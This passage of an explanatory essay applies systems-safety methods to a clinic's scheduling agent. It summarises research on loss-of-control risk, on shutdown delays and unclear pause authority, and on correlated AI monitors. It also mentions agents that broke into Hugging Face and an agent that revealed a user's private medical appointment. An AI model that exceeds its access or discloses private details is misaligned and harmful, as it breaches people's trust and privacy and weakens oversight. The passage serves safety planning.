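*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example similar to the clinic's. An agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar moves a work meeting and tells a colleague why, revealing that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive requirements and turned them into rules for software outside the model to enforce. One rule stops the agent from sending private details to anyone not attending the event, unless the user agrees. Another makes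 it notify every attendee after a change. They then had a program search through possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length, and it found leaks only when the rules were off.

The clinic could use such a rule to stop the agent from telling one patient about another's treatment when it explains a change of time. But the guarantee covers only Doshi and colleagues' formal model, and they had not yet built the enforcement software. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because if somebody marks a sensitive appointment as public, the rule won't stop the agent from disclosing it.

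*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, pieced together from real companies' public documents. It found that staff might shut an agent down too late because a warning had not reached them or the decision took too long. The documents also mentioned a power to pause or restrict an agent but did not specify who held it.

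Carlucci and colleagues' paper dates from June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both findings fit OpenAI's handling of its early warnings fairly well. But the paper describes a different use of agents, and it lists about 50 gaps in the documents alone, so some of its findings were likely to fit whatever incident came next.

STPA can also lead to a remedy that does not work. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 ways they could arise when doctors use diagnostic software. Doctors might trust it too much, or ignore it when it is right. The paper proposed warning the doctor when two methods of explaining the software's answer disagree. On 40 skin images, two methods of highlighting the important part of the picture overlapped by an average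 of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper counted anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. A warning based on that measure would appear on nearly every image, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

Another obstacle is the time these analyses take. In the 2023 study, people who already knew the method needed 10 to 12 hours for each analysis of one stage of the product. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, had a language model do much of the work for an app that recommends walking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and they merged these into 50. They also found that nobody had a duty to check the monitoring dashboard in their first design. But a tool that writes hazard analyses can make mistakes too, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an attempt to run STPA on such a tool.

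None of these researchers followed a group of AI systems to see whether the hazards they found led to harm, or whether most harm came from hazards they had missed.

### Five questions for the clinic

To check for tight coupling, the clinic should ask how long a wrong rebooking stays easy to undo. The booking system's records would show how quickly other patients take the slots the agent frees. If this usually happens within ten minutes and staff review the changes at the end of the day, they will be too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out this difference in speed between people and AI as hard to overcome. The clinic could hold each freed slot until the next morning. It could also follow Kasneci and Kasneci's advice to let an agent take low-risk actions alone, require confirmation for medium-risk ones, and have somebody check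 high-risk ones independently. Moving a routine check-up might be low-risk, and moving a cancer scan high-risk.

Someone could look for unread warnings by finding out who heard about each of the last 20 drafts that nurses corrected for a medical reason. The nurse may have told no one, or a supplier's help desk may have closed the case without a reply. If so, the clinic needs to name a person who must answer such reports within a fixed time and can switch off rebooking without asking the manager.

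Schedule pressure is harder to measure, because everyone in a clinic is busy. The best evidence is the dated record of the decision to start using the agent. It may show that staff dropped a test to meet the launch date, or that someone who asked for a delay had to prove that the agent was dangerous. The clinic may also have cut nurses' hours because it expected the agent to save time, which would make it expensive to admit that the agent needs more checking. The remedy is to write down the conditions for switching on each ability before setting a date, and to leave rebooking off until the agent has met the conditions for it.

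To judge the human backup, the clinic needs to know how many bad drafts the nurse would catch on an ordinary afternoon. The studies of people reviewing AI showed that approval rates don't measure this. The clinic could test it by planting drafts with known errors among the real ones, making sure that no planted draft could reach a patient. It would need a good number of them, since a nurse who caught all 20 planted errors might still be missing as many as one in seven errors overall. If nurses miss too many, giving them more time may not be enough. Carlucci and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer who reads an AI system's explanation alongside its work tends to confirm what the explanation says. The software could instead show the patient's message first and have the nurse record how urgent it is before the draft appears.

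Safeguards that look independent could fail together if they share a component. Suppose the clinic buys a second AI product to check for urgent messages the agent has missed. If each product independently misses 5 per cent of them, both will miss only one urgent message in 400. If both run on the same model, they may miss nearly the same messages, and the second check will add little. The clinic can ask both suppliers which model they use, then run the two products on the same old messages and count the errors they share. If they share many, a simple filter that sends any message containing a danger word straight to a nurse might add more safety than a second AI product. An update to a shared model could also change both products at once, so the clinic should repeat the test after each update.

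### Imagining the failure first

All five questions come from old disasters, so they may miss dangers specific to the clinic. A pre-mortem is a quick way to find some of them. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in Harvard Business Review in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons.

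At the clinic, the manager might ask staff to imagine that it is next summer and a patient has died after the agent handled their message. A receptionist might write that some patients send messages on Friday night because they don't want to bother the emergency line, and that nobody reads the drafts until Monday. The supplier is unlikely to know this. The exercise also makes it easier to speak up, because the leader has asked for bad news. MITRE's *AI Fails*, a website of lessons from AI failures, says that planning for failure makes people uncomfortable, so they avoid the subject.

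In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that the failure has already happened, which helps it think of causes. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that this can also make each cause seem more likely than it is. The clinic should therefore treat the listed causes as things to check, and not assume that the most vivid one is the greatest risk.

### Reporting what nearly went wrong

After launch, the clinic can learn from near misses about problems that nobody imagined. The best-known model for this comes from American aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

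The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

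A similar reporting scheme for medical AI could find problems that no single clinic would recognise. If 40 clinics use the same agent and each reports that it once overlooked the same unusual symptom, whoever collects the reports would see 40 cases of a mistake that each clinic saw only once. The reports would not show how common the mistake was, because some cases would go unnoticed or unreported.

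The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shares reports and also sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and rate each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies accept this partly because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Bhardwaj argues in the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are likewise "hostages of one another" and could regulate themselves in a similar way.

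AI companies would probably find it hard to copy either approach. When the nuclear institute began in 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed report of a model's weakness could help a rival or an attacker. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator, the NRC. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant kept running until the NRC shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

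Aviation's offer of immunity does not work as well in other fields either. Pilots report partly to protect their licences. A nurse or a software engineer may be more afraid of an employer, and a reporting scheme can't guarantee that the employer won't retaliate.

AI systems have an advantage because an agent's actions leave records even when nobody notices a problem. The clinic could search these records, as Anthropic did with its old tests. For example, it could look for patients who went to hospital within two days of a reassuring reply. But it would find only the kinds of failure it thought to look for.

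### What the answers cannot tell the clinic

Answering a list of questions can become a routine that never changes anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worry that outside audits of AI companies could become a "checkbox exercise", and note that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The clinic should therefore repeat the relevant questions whenever the model, the agent's permissions or the number of nurses changes, instead of once a year. If the clinic has gone through its list ten times without delaying or restricting anything, either the agent is unusually safe or people have learned which answers to give.

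Most clinics, including those that don't use AI, would do badly on some of the five questions. Receptionists lose phone messages, and tired nurses overlook symptoms. A bad answer is a reason to fix something, but it does not show that the agent is more dangerous than what it replaced. To find that out, the clinic would have to measure how often urgent messages are missed before it buys the agent, and few organisations think to do this in time.

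None of these methods gives the probability of a serious accident. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because there is too little public data on how often they occur. Jackson and colleagues report that there is still no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods. The clinic can still decide what to fix first by considering how badly each failure could hurt a patient, whether staff could reverse it and how much it would cost to fix.

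Using the agent will produce some data, but mostly about small mistakes. If the agent moves 2,000 appointments without seriously harming a patient, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 670.
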